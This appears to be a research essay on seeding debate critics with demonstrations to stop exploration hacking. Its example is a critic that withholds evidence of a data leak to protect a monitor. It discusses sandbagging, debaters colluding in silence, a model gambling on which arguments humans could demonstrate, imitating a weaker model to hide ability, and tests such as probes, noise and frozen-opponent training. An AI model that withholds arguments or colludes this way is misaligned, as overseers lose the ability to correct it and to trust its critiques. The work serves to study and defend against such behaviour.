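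### Five stages at which correction can fail

In *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, the same researchers turned their diagnosis into the five-stage account of how RL removes a behaviour. An unwanted behaviour can survive if any one stage fails. The table applies the five stages to the critic that withholds the data leak.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it could fail for the data leak |
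|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Training includes prompts on which the critic would withhold | No training debate concerns a monitor that the critic would want to protect |
| Execution failure | The critic sometimes fails to withhold | It leaves out the leak every time |
| Reward change | The slip changes the reward | The judge prefers complaints about charts |
| Policy update | The reward changes the critic's weights | All the critiques in a group earn the same reward |
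| Generalisation | The change carries over to other prompts | The critic exposes leaks only in debates like the ones it practised |

Seeding acts mainly on the second stage, but the two debate experiments had problems at other stages. In the first, a weak judge reduced the change in reward. In the second, the debaters encountered health questions and failed to hide what they were doing. They lost reward for it and changed as a result, but improvement on other topics did not carry over to health. More demonstrations on those other topics might not have helped.

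Withholding an argument may be harder to interrupt than the underperformance in many experiments. Brown and colleagues point out that always answering "A" is trivial, whereas deliberately choosing a wrong answer requires working out the right one, which creates chances to slip. A critic that omits the leak can write about something else. Brown and colleagues also warn that penalties for clumsy withholding may teach a model to withhold more subtly. The debaters in the second experiment lost reward when their arguments gave them away, so they were rewarded for hiding their reasons as well as for answering correctly.

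They list three conditions under which SFT on demonstrations should work best. First, somebody must be able to produce the demonstrations, which is the only condition they mark as required. Second, the developer must be able to place the demonstrations on or near the inputs where the model withholds. Third, what the model learns from them must be likely to generalise. Splitting threatens the third condition, which makes the second harder to meet, because demonstrations may have to be on the same topic as those inputs to count as "near". They suggest that demonstrations on a related task could also help, provided the model would withhold there too.

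Their possible remedies for splitting include rewording the training questions, varying the prompts, and writing the start of the model's reasoning for it. Changing the share of health questions worked in their experiment, but they don't consider it a realistic remedy because they knew exactly which topic the debaters were underperforming on. They didn't test any realistic remedies, and they say one might easily break their model organisms.

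No later study appears to have tested seeding on debaters that withhold arguments. The closest result is for models working alone, where *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that SFT and RL together can reliably restore withheld performance even with weak supervision.

### Debaters that already start from demonstrations

Seeding would not require a new kind of training pipeline. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues began with SFT on debate transcripts because a small open model first had to learn to debate. They mixed in one instruction-following example for every two other examples so that the model wouldn't forget how to follow instructions. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained had also gone through SFT before it started debating.

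In the second stage of the 2024 study, the model wrote two speeches at each of its turns, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The version with only SFT won an estimated 31% of its debates against the other versions, while the fully trained one won 67%. The final model also quoted 96% more words from the story under debate. However, the model wrote both speeches in each pair, so it couldn't learn an argument from the comparison if neither speech contained it. An argument that was missing from the transcripts and that the model never tried would have stayed missing.

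Transcripts that teach a model to quote evidence and answer its opponent may not contain any of the arguments it withholds, so we learn little from training on them about which demonstrations would get the model to make those arguments.

### Whether the judge rewards the argument

A seeded argument lasts only if the judge gives it more votes, on average, than the critic's other arguments. Debate experiments on models that weren't withholding anything show how often the judge could fail to do this.

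Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems in an experiment similar to the second one by Brown and colleagues. The critics learnt to win with spurious critiques. Brown and colleagues note that these critiques fooled weaker judges and that extra rounds made accuracy worse. A critic that wins this way has little reason to keep a seeded argument. If empty objections earn 0.9 and the leak earns 0.95, the advantage is only 0.05. Spurious critiques also harm the proposer's training, because the proposer loses about equally often with a sound result and a false one. Even so, Kenton and colleagues describe the proposers in that experiment as becoming more accurate, so a proposer can still improve against a bad critic.

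At Google DeepMind, the critic won almost every debate until Kenton and colleagues capped the length of its critiques. When a critic wins that often, it earns nearly full reward whether it raises the leak or an empty objection, so RL can't train it to prefer the leak. The cap restored some of the difference in reward. The critic could still raise the leak under the cap, since the demonstration given earlier is 49 words long and the tightest cap was 50.

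The same experiments show how quickly RL can override a critic's initial behaviour. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only flaws that mattered. Another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way, looking for faults and quibbling over wording. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later. A prompt shapes behaviour less strongly than SFT does, but a developer shouldn't expect a careful, honest style learnt from demonstrations to survive if the judge rewards something else.

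Kenton and colleagues also tested more directly whether a critic is rewarded for arguing for the truth. They trained it on fixed solutions for which they knew the correct answers. The critic learnt to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it made slow progress when it had to convince the usual judge of the true verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. This task is harder than ordinary criticism, because the critic sometimes had to defend a correct solution, but it shows that a critic can recognise a wrong solution and still get little reward for saying so.

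Some arguments seem easier to reward than others. Google DeepMind's critic convinced the judge when it pointed out steps that the proposer had really skipped. After the researchers weakened the judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs such as invented quotations, and its valid critiques were almost all about copying mistakes, which are simple to check. The data leak is also simple to check, because the judge can compare two entries. A seeded critique that names the entries is more likely to survive RL than one that only claims the data are contaminated.

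When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer an extra turn to answer the critique, the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was in two-turn debates. The extra turn made no difference with the ordinary judge. It could either help or hurt a seeded argument. Suppose that without a reply the leak wins six of eight votes and a bluff wins five. If the proposer can expose the bluff, cutting it to two votes, but can only cut the leak to five with a smooth excuse, the leak's advantage rises from one vote to three. If the excuse works better than that, the advantage shrinks or disappears, and the critic has no turn left in this format to explain why the excuse fails.

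A developer could add that turn, but longer debates also slowed recovery in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. It's also unclear how much critics gain from such answers. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected their judge's decisions, and the judge was just as accurate in debates with one speech per side as in debates with two.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Before spending money on demonstrations, a developer could test whether the judge is capable enough by giving it debates about planted flaws and checking whether the correct critique beats the critic's usual complaints.

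### A reward for speaking and a reason to stay quiet

Debate has one advantage over the tasks in the earlier studies because it is a zero-sum game, in which a critic is rewarded at once for exposing the leak to a competent judge. Brown and colleagues say this puts strong pressure on each debater to break any agreement to stay silent. But they think the shared motive for silence in self-play could also be strong.

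The balance between these two forces depends mostly on how often the critic slips and makes an argument it usually withholds, because RL can reward the critic for speaking up only when it does. Seeding, or training the critic on demonstrated arguments, produces more debates in which it speaks up. The proposer loses those debates, so it also has a reason to stop presenting results that depend on leaked data, although it may learn to write better excuses instead. Seeding and debate therefore strengthen each other as long as the judge recognises the argument.

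A critic with a 1% chance of letting the leak slip in any one speech has about a 4% chance of doing so at least once in four speeches. Longer debates might therefore help, but the experiment by Brown and colleagues didn't show this benefit. Its debaters already made plenty of mistakes, so extra chances to slip may have helped little compared with the harm from delaying the reward and from splitting.

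That experiment is also only weak evidence that collusion will fail. The debaters were clumsily following an instruction, not pursuing their own goals. A more capable model would make fewer slips, and its copies could stay silent together without communicating, so the developer couldn't rely on catching them by monitoring the debate for hidden messages.

In a summary of their results, Kenton and colleagues say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win, and that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to begin debate training before the model is misaligned enough to collude, so that colluding never becomes advantageous. The same reasoning favours seeding early. A critic that has practised exposing leaks since before it had any reason to hide them would need to unlearn a habit that keeps earning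 reward before it started hiding them.

Training can fail to teach models the behaviour that a debate's rules reward. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied prover–estimator games, a variant of debate in which one model makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The rules favour honest play in theory, but during training the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Likewise, even if speaking up is the critic's best strategy in the long run, RL may not find it.

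A developer could weaken the shared motive by using a different model as the critic. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, training with outside critics that didn't learn during training worked no better than training without a critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. A second model that also learns would avoid this problem, but it would need roughly twice the memory. The developer could first train it on demonstrations chosen for the proposer's likely faults.

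## What happens when the needed arguments are beyond what people or weaker models can write?

The data leak is an easy case because anybody who opened the two files could write the critique that exposes it. But developers want debate mainly for work they can't check themselves, and some of the decisive arguments about that work may not occur to any person or trusted model, so nobody can demonstrate them. If seeding helps with those arguments at all, it does so by making the critic more willing to make arguments that nobody showed it.

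### Three classes of argument

An argument is writable if the people training the critic, or the weaker models they trust, could produce it themselves. It is recognisable if they couldn't produce it but would see that it was right once the critic made it. It is opaque if they couldn't tell whether it was right even after the critic made it.

The argument about the leak of identical files is writable. Suppose instead that a script had translated each of the 460 leaked samples into a different programming language, renamed everything in it and split it across several files. A search for duplicates would find nothing, and no reviewer would match test sample 17 with the right entry among 50,000 in the training data, but a strong critic might. Once the critic names the pair and describes the translation, the judge can repeat the translation and compare the results, so the argument is recognisable.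 Now suppose the critic has studied the monitor's weights and concludes that the monitor will miss any sabotage written by next year's models. This argument is opaque because it rests on thousands of steps that neither a person nor the judge can follow, and next year's models don't exist yet to test it on.

Seeding works directly on arguments that people or weaker models can write. In their Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris and Stastny describe its limit, which is that imitation guarantees performance only up to the level shown in the data, or the level the model can imitate if that is lower. A model that plays chess like a grandmaster after imitating grandmasters may have been able to play much better all along. They add that the best way for an AI system to solve a problem may differ from the best way for a person. A critic that can read all 50,000 training entries at once does not need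 the shortcuts a human auditor would demonstrate, and its best arguments may depend on not taking them.

Recognisable arguments are the critical case because the critic can make them, the judge would reward them, and RL would reinforce them as soon as they appeared. The critic only has to try one, but people can't write the example that would get it to do so.

If the judge can't tell an opaque argument from a bluff, $r$ is no higher than $b$ in the earlier formula. RL would then not reinforce the argument even if the critic made it in every debate, so a misaligned critic wouldn't need to withhold it during training.

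Arguments can move between these classes. A reviewer with a tool that compares what programs do rather than how they look might find the disguised leak. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest having AI-assisted people write debates, or inserting human-written arguments into debates between two AI systems, which would make more arguments writable. More rounds of debate might make some opaque arguments recognisable by reducing them to steps the judge can check. An extra turn helped the weakened judge that Kenton and colleagues used.

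### What one mistake could cost the critic

Greenblatt concedes in the Redwood Research notes that training on known flaws won't necessarily get a critic to raise a critique that it is very confident no human could have made. Such a critic could make the arguments somebody else might find, withhold the rest, and still do very well on every flaw the trainer knew about.

Greenblatt replies that the critic has to judge correctly which arguments people can demonstrate. Planting a flaw can be far easier than finding it, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring their product. The trainer can write the script that disguises the 460 samples, run it, and then demonstrate the full critique, including the pairs. A critic that sees only the finished project might conclude that nobody could have found those pairs, and so not mention them. The trainer would then have a demonstration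 of the kind of argument the critic meant to withhold. Greenblatt suggests that training on it could generalize to critiques that are beyond people.

This would extend the exploration cascade to arguments that people can't write. People must be able to write the first argument in the chain, but they only need to be able to judge the later ones, which RL can reinforce when the critic samples them.

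A simple way to think about whether such a chain keeps going is to let $m$ be the average number of further withheld arguments that each newly reinforced one brings out and gets reinforced. If $m$ is below 1, a single mistake releases

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

arguments on average. That is two if $m$ is 0.5 and ten if $m$ is 0.9. If $m$ is above 1, the chain can run until few withheld arguments are left. Opaque arguments add nothing to $m$, since the judge doesn't reward them.

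Nobody has measured $m$. One of Greenblatt's open questions is whether cascades ever happen. He notes that RL was reasonably, but not extremely, sample-efficient on password-locked models, and he takes this as some evidence against a rapid cascade.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how unlikely the withheld arguments are at the start. In the earlier model, every withheld argument shared a penalty $d$, and one demonstration made each of the others about 230 times as likely. If the critic is especially careful to withhold arguments it believes nobody else could find, each might start with a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a million. After one demonstration, such an argument would still be expected to appear only about 0.04 times in 160,000 samples. Nine varied demonstrations would make it about 18,000 times as likely, enough to appear about three times.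 So a modest set of demonstrations could start a cascade, but only if the same penalty applies to the arguments people can write and the ones they can't.

Shlegeris and Stastny explain how that condition might fail. In their picture, the model's behaviour depends on a global decision about whether to underperform at all and a local decision about whether to underperform on this type of input. Training might change only the local decision, so that the critic stops underperforming on translated copies but not on anything else. A scheming model could even reason, on each input, about whether people are likely to have demonstrated good performance there. Training would then teach it to predict the demonstrations better.

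They also give reasons to think this would be hard. The model has no memory between inputs and no obvious way to store a list of what people have demonstrated. For each input, it has to predict whether there is a demonstration, then perform well if it expects one and badly if it doesn't. It has to do this consistently within a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). As in their Linux example, it helps if the model knows in advance what to avoid. A critic that worked out the disguised leak as soon as it read the files could avoid mentioning it, but one that would notice the leak only halfway through writing about something else might give it away first.

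### The objection in the comments

A commenter on Greenblatt's post was less hopeful, arguing that imitating people does little good in a field where the model is even mildly superhuman, because the model can still perform at any level between theirs and its own best. Imitation might even make matters worse by suggesting a strategy, since writing like a capable human is an excellent way to hide greater ability. On this view, training a model to a given level without leaving it room to withhold requires a way of exploring near that level, which human examples don't provide. The 2024 overshoot test slightly supports the worry about imitation.

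The commenter suggested an RL method that keeps trying a broad range of good strategies, so that a strategy goes untried only if its expected reward is low. Greenblatt answered that this would work with infinite data, but that with finite data, good strategies need a substantial probability of being sampled. Making the probability merely positive is easy but nearly useless. For instance, a trainer could replace 1% of the critic's token choices with random picks from a vocabulary of 100,000, which would give each token a probability of at least one in ten million. If the critic otherwise avoids one token that the argument needs, the argument will appear an average of about 0.016 times in 160,000 samples. If it avoids five such tokens, the guaranteed probability falls to $10^{-35}$.

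Greenblatt agreed with much of the rest, but thought that with good countermeasures, a model would have to be extremely confident that humans couldn't produce an argument before withholding it. He imagined 100,000 carefully targeted examples and edits. At 50 minutes each, they would take one person about 44 years of work, which a large AI company could afford.

A follow-up comment asked why the model would have to be *extremely* confident. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that people have demonstrated some argument, and that making the argument freely would lead training to change its values. Withholding looks like a good gamble. Greenblatt accepted this for any single argument but pointed out that the model has to take the gamble many times. If it withholds 100 arguments and each has an independent 5% chance of being among the demonstrations, the chance that at least one of them is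 there is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

If the critic withholds 100 arguments, each can have only about a 0.01% chance if the overall risk is to stay near 1%, since $1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 0.01$. With 1,000 withheld arguments, the limit for each falls to about 0.001%. These small probabilities are the reason for the word "extremely".

The 99.4% chance of catching at least one of the 100 arguments assumes that people miss each one independently. But people miss flaws for shared reasons, and a team that never thinks of disguised copies will miss every argument of that kind. If the arguments fall into five families of 20, and the demonstrations contain either all of a family or none of it, the chance drops to about 23%. If they all belong to one family, it is 5%. Collecting more examples doesn't help much if they come from the same few families. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set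 of open-source language models, warns that inserting errors into mathematics papers can produce errors that would not arise in practice. Even a thousand planted flaws like these might include none of the kind the critic would withhold.

Shared errors can also work against the critic. Suppose it estimates a 0.01% risk of being caught for each of 100 arguments, or about 1% overall. If it has misjudged what people can do, it has probably made the same error for every argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has, and that the true risk is then 5% per argument. The overall chance of at least one being caught is then about 11%. Planted flaws make this error more likely, because the critic has to estimate both what people could discover and what they could have planted themselves.

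Catching an argument also doesn't help much if the critic loses only that one. On average the 5% risk exposes five arguments in 100, which leaves 95. Suppose a critic has 99 arguments that nobody can demonstrate and is deciding whether to withhold a hundredth, with a 5% risk. If it gets away with it, it keeps one more argument. If not, it loses that argument and a share $t$ of the other 99. If it values them all equally, the gamble breaks even when

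$$0.95 = 0.05 \times 99\,t,$$

which gives $t \approx 0.19$. The commenter is right about this critic if less than about a fifth of its withheld arguments would follow the first one out, and Greenblatt is right if more would. Greenblatt said that he hadn't worked out a precise model, and he didn't claim that his countermeasures would reliably prevent withholding. He argued only that they remain useful when the model is better than people.

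### How much transfer would have to make up

The same quantity governs how quickly seeding weakens as critics improve. Let $f$ be the share of the needed critiques that people can write, and let $t$ now be the share of the rest that the critic starts making because of what it learnt from the demonstrations. If seeding recovers every writable critique, total coverage is

$$f + (1-f)\,t.$$

| Share that people can write ($f$) | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
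|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

These numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has estimated $f$ or $t$ for a debater. With $t$ at 0.5, coverage falls from 0.85 to 0.60 as $f$ falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Each ten-point drop in $f$ lowers coverage by only five points, because transfer makes up the other five.

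The formula probably overestimates coverage. It holds $t$ fixed as $f$ falls, even though the remaining arguments get further from anything people can demonstrate. If $t$ fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over the same range, coverage would fall from 0.85 to 0.28. The formula also assumes that every uncovered critique is recognisable. If a share $h$ of all critiques is opaque, transfer can work only on the rest, and coverage becomes $f + (1-f-h)\,t$, which is 0.45 when $f = 0.2$, $h = 0.3$ and $t = 0.5$. Finally, the formula counts all critiques equally, but a critic protecting a bad monitor will withhold the ones that matter most.

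Existing experiments suggest very different values of $t$. In the 2024 study, demonstrations in one area of mathematics unlocked the others almost completely, which would put $t$ near 1. The model called Oak and the debaters that showed generalisation splitting would put it near 0. Jang and colleagues' selective locks also show that a model can maintain a fairly sharp boundary.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* has the most relevant result for arguments above the demonstrator's level. According to The Decoder's article *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, SFT on a weaker supervisor's work followed by RL recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, though this depended on the models being unable to tell training from deployment. A critic might also distinguish arguments that people could have written from those they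 could not, but none of these experiments built that distinction into a model.

The results sit near the two ends of the range, depending on whether one disposition or several caused the withholding, so there is no particular reason to expect a value of 0.5. If $t$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 and $f$ is 0.2, coverage averages 0.60, but the developer will have either 0.92 or 0.28 and may not know which. Greenblatt himself wrote in the comments that it would be crazy to bet the world on countermeasures with a 50% chance of working.

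### Have models already gone beyond the experts?

The share $f$ depends on the field, and in mathematics it may already be dropping. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture implies that a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant never sends two different points to the same place. The counterexample is a map that has such a determinant but does send different points to the same place. Others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day.

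Both are recognisable arguments. A critic in a debate about either conjecture could have won with a refutation that no mathematician had managed to write and that no trainer could have demonstrated beforehand. These models did produce their arguments, however. The results show that such arguments exist and that experts can check them, but not whether a model would have offered them if it had a reason to withhold them.

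Finding mistakes in other people's work is closer to a critic's job. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct. After people had reviewed the set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) recorded that 135 of the original 350 problems had been corrected and another 12 removed, 42% in total. Experts had missed many errors that other experts could confirm, but this doesn't show that they were unable to find them. Epoch AI's notices also don't separate the errors that a model found from those that people found during the review.

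Liu also describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another judges each proposed error separately. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, it found a nontrivial mistake that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions survived. In another case, three other AI systems found nothing wrong with a draft proof in number theory after twelve rounds of checks, and OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. Liu's own group works on OSVerify, so these are not independent tests. It's also unclear how much of OpenAI's internal review was done by people, since Liu's summary attributes the oversights to a model.

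OSVerify relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find, which is also what makes an argument recognisable. On a benchmark built from mathematicians' unpublished research problems, a deliberately weak model running OSVerify rejected 58% of invalid proofs while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. A majority vote of 16 verdicts by the same model on whole proofs rejected 36% of the invalid ones. A judge that can't find what is wrong with a proof may still be able to assess a specific alleged error.

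Economics provides evidence on the other side. A 1985 paper by Jean Tirole on asset bubbles contains a false claim that went unnoticed for 40 years, until Pham and Toda published a counterexample in May 2026. Toda then gave the original paper to several AI systems and reported the results in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026). Each system at first endorsed the claim, at least in essentials, and none found the error until Toda guided it there. With memory and web search off, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified the gap after just one pointed question. After several more prompts, it built a valid counterexample different from the published one.

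In that case, two people had written the decisive argument, while the models could recognise it but not produce it. Toda's tests cover four papers chosen because Toda already knew their flaws, and stronger models have appeared since. The tests still suggest that $f$ remains high in some fields, and that a demonstration by the right expert can contain an argument a frontier model wouldn't have found. Developers can't safely assume that this will last. They also can't infer much about AI safety research from either field, since neither Liu nor Toda tested models on flaws that a model might have an incentive to hide.

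### Persuasive arguments and correct ones

Models can also outdo experts at changing people's minds, which is a different ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The AI systems moved people towards the position being argued by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after coaching that let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

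The AI's advantage over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to messages of human length and speed, so that advantage isn't evidence of arguments that people can't write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

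For a debate trainer, this is mostly a warning about the judge. If a judge responds to volume as those participants did, a critic can beat a short, correct demonstration by making many plausible complaints, and RL will then train away the demonstrated style. Nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so an opposing debater might have exposed some of the false claims, and length limits would presumably help too. But human persuasive skill is a poor thing to demonstrate anyway, because the critic can already surpass it and demonstrating it doesn't bring out withheld facts.

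In mathematics, a correct argument can be too long for people to assess. Liu lists a 108-page construction from August 2026 that experts considered plausible and were still checking in November. A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on 20 November, consists of a short note and reportedly about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could judge an argument that long by reading it, but a computer can check proofs written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* points out that such a check is only reliable if the formal statement expresses the problem correctly, and Liu notes a dispute over this in an OpenAI proof about fluid flow.

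A proof checker like Lean lets a debate judge reward some arguments that the judge can't follow, but only if people agree on a formal statement of what the argument is meant to prove. They can do this for many theorems, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a monitor to catch the sabotage that matters.

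## How could developers tell whether a seeded debater is still withholding?

Suppose that after seeding and RL, the critic exposes nearly every planted leak, and further training no longer improves it. A developer would see the same result whether the critic had stopped withholding arguments altogether or had stopped withholding only the kinds that somebody demonstrated. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues holds only if the developer can tell these two possibilities apart.

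### The gap in the safety case

Withholding threatens the first of the safety case's four main claims, which is that debate training has brought the debaters close to the best available play. The other three are that debaters who play that well are rarely wrong, that continued training keeps errors rare during deployment, and that the company can tolerate the few errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues define the best available play as an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much expected reward by switching to any other policy. The developer has to show that debaters with realistic computing power could play this way, and that training has converged. Diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs are evidence of convergence, but training may have converged only to a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a large one would. For example, a critic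 that writes excellent complaints about charts might gain no reward by rewording them but a lot by comparing the data files.

To rule this out, Buhl and colleagues argue that exploration hacking is the main thing that could hold training at a worse equilibrium, so the developer must exclude it. They call the first claim "mostly a hunch", since training can also get stuck for ordinary reasons, and they have only early ideas for how to exclude exploration hacking. They describe the need for exploration guarantees as a major gap, and strongly expect that closing it will take new white-box techniques, which look inside the model.

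An exploration guarantee concerns only forgone reward, so nobody has to define or detect scheming, but it can miss withholding that loses the critic little or no reward. Suppose pointing out the data leak would win all eight of the judge's votes. A critic that instead makes a complaint about charts, which wins two, forgoes 0.75. If it has another sound objection that wins seven, it forgoes only 0.125. The judge still rejects the false result in that case, but the developer never learns that the data leaked. The critic forgoes no reward by withholding an opaque argument, which the judge can't tell from a bluff, so no test based on forgone reward will reveal that withholding.

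Holding several debates is no better than holding one if the critic withholds the same argument each time. Buhl and colleagues would check an important research paper in several separate debates and use it only if it survives them all. If each debate independently missed a false result 10% of the time, three debates would all miss it 0.1% of the time. That kind of withholding would make the misses correlated, so the safety case requires exploration guarantees for the checking model too.

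### Estimating what the critic could have found

One proposal is to train a second model, an exploration predictor, to estimate how much more reward a debater would earn by exploring further. It could learn from ordinary training runs by looking at a critic halfway through and predicting how much the critic later improved. If it predicted almost no further gain for a seeded critic, the developer would have some evidence that RL hadn't stopped too early. But an ordinary run doesn't show what the critic would have earned from an argument it never tried. Locked models could supply examples of missed reward, since experimenters know how much these models are missing, but the predictor might just learn to recognise artificial locks.

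*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) describes a related tool for reasoning tasks. It groups a model's possible solutions into clusters, predicts the probability of each, and picks out the most likely clusters that no sample has reached, so that training can steer the model towards them. This should help with strategies that a model has merely neglected, but a withheld argument with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled would probably rank near the bottom.

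Buhl and colleagues also suggest sampling many arguments from a trusted model and taking the best. If a weaker model can find a winning critique given enough attempts, a stronger critic should be able to find one given enough training, so the best sample sets a lower bound on what to expect. Suppose the trusted model exposes a certain kind of leak in 2% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts exposes it is

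$$1-0.98^{64} \approx 0.73,$$

and with 256 attempts it is over 0.99. If the trained critic exposes such leaks in only 30% of debates, the developer has good reason to be suspicious. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) offers a way to make this cheaper, by estimating the best reward to expect from a large number of samples using a smaller number. It would be risky to apply such an estimate to the suspect critic itself, because the scores of its complaints about charts contain no sign of the leak.

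Seeding makes this benchmark less informative. If the demonstrations came from the trusted model's best samples, the trainer has already taught the critic to reach the benchmark, and a pass mostly shows that the imitation worked. A critic that scores 80% against a benchmark of 73% also passes, even if it could score 95%. If the trusted model has almost no chance of noticing a disguised leak, more samples won't help. The developer also needs a reliable way to choose the best sample. A fallible judge might choose the most persuasive bluff out of 256, which would set the benchmark too high and make an honest critic seem to be withholding.

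Developers could also change information that shouldn't matter and see whether the critic's performance changes, as Greenblatt suggests in notes for Redwood Research. They could give the critic the same leaked files twice, describing the project once as a sabotage monitor and once as a spam filter. If the critic exposes the leak in 85% of the spam-filter debates and 40% of the monitor debates, it is probably treating monitors differently. This comparison can uncover an argument that no person could have written, because the critic supplies it under one of the descriptions, but it fails if the critic withholds the argument under both.

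### Training the opponent against a frozen debater

In another test from the safety case, developers hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, the opponent has found no serious weakness in it, which is evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking.

A developer could test a seeded critic by freezing it and training the proposer against it. If the critic never mentions disguised leaks, the proposer will win more often when it reports results based on them, and RL will teach it to report more such results. The test works if the proposer comes across a kind of false result that the critic lets through, so nobody has to write the missing argument.

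Testing the proposer is harder. The developer would freeze the proposer and train a new critic, which would have to find the argument that defeats the proposer. If the critic starts from the same withholding model, it may never try that argument, in which case the proposer will pass. A pass would be more convincing if the critic started from a different model or were seeded with fresh demonstrations.

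Average rewards can also hide the problem. If only 1% of debates concern safety monitors and the frozen critic goes from winning all of those to losing all of them, its overall win rate falls by one percentage point. That is less than the standard error of 1.1 points for a sample of 2,000 debates with a win rate near 50%. The developer would have to measure the change separately for each topic on which the critic might withhold arguments.

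A large fall doesn't prove withholding either, because the proposer may have learnt to fool the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls preventing this an open challenge. To tell which happened, the developer would need to read the debates that the critic newly loses, or rescore them with a judge that is told which flaws they contain.

### Looking inside the model

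All of these tests require some model to produce the better argument, or at least a false result that the argument would defeat. A white-box method might not require either, which is a good reason to want one.

Buhl and colleagues mention two mathematical approaches. In the first, developers would build a formal explanation of how the network produces its behaviour, then use it to predict whether training converged because it reached equilibrium or because exploration failed. The second draws on singular learning theory, which studies how a network's behaviour depends on the structure around its trained weights. Developers would use it to look for additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. A critic that still applied a shared penalty to everything it withholds should be unusually sensitive to the right example, so if developers found no such example after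 seeding, the shared penalty would probably be gone. But if people have to supply the candidate examples, the analysis could miss a separate penalty on arguments they can't write.

Jang and colleagues have since tried a simpler method on locked models, adding random noise to the small set of extra weights that contained their programming lock. As they added noise, accuracy fell steadily without the cue that triggered underperformance, but with the cue it rose at first and then collapsed. This suggests that moderate noise damaged the lock before the ability.

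Noise helped less in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. They compared each model's best accuracy under noise with its accuracy without noise. On tasks where the models were underperforming, the best score was 9.4% higher on average, but it was also 3.8% higher on tasks where they were performing well, so a higher score under noise is weak evidence that a particular critic is withholding. Models that had only been told to underperform typically doubled their scores, so noise may work best against the shallowest kind of withholding.

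Deception probes, which are simple classifiers that run on a model's internal activations, gave clearly raised scores on many tasks for Cedar, the locked model that underperformed broadly, and lower scores once it had its password. They failed on Oak, the other locked model, which underperformed on only one task. The red team had also taught some models to overuse double negatives, which caused false alarms. The blue team didn't trust its probes enough to rely on them, and before it could train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly.

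A probe needs a baseline of cases where the model isn't withholding. Seeding might supply one, since developers can verify that the critic exposes the demonstrated flaws. But the more the seeded debates differ from the ones under suspicion, the harder it is to interpret a difference in probe scores.

Seeding could make it harder to spot withholding in the critic's writing. Jang and colleagues found that a monitor that saw only the final answers could distinguish their locked models, which followed an explicit plan to underperform, from smaller models that lacked the ability. But Taylor and colleagues' red team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, and the blue team's transcript analysis didn't catch it. A critic seeded with a weaker model's critiques has similarly been trained to write like a weaker model.

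### An experiment on seeding itself

Finally, developers could argue from model organisms, which here are models that researchers have built to withhold. If seeding reliably stops these models from withholding, the developer's own seeded model is less likely to be withholding still. The argument is stronger the more closely the model organisms resemble the developer's model. Shlegeris and Stastny, in Redwood Research's essay on strategic underperformance, expect training to stop underperformance easily in some domains and see little hope in others, so success with programming might not carry over to research.

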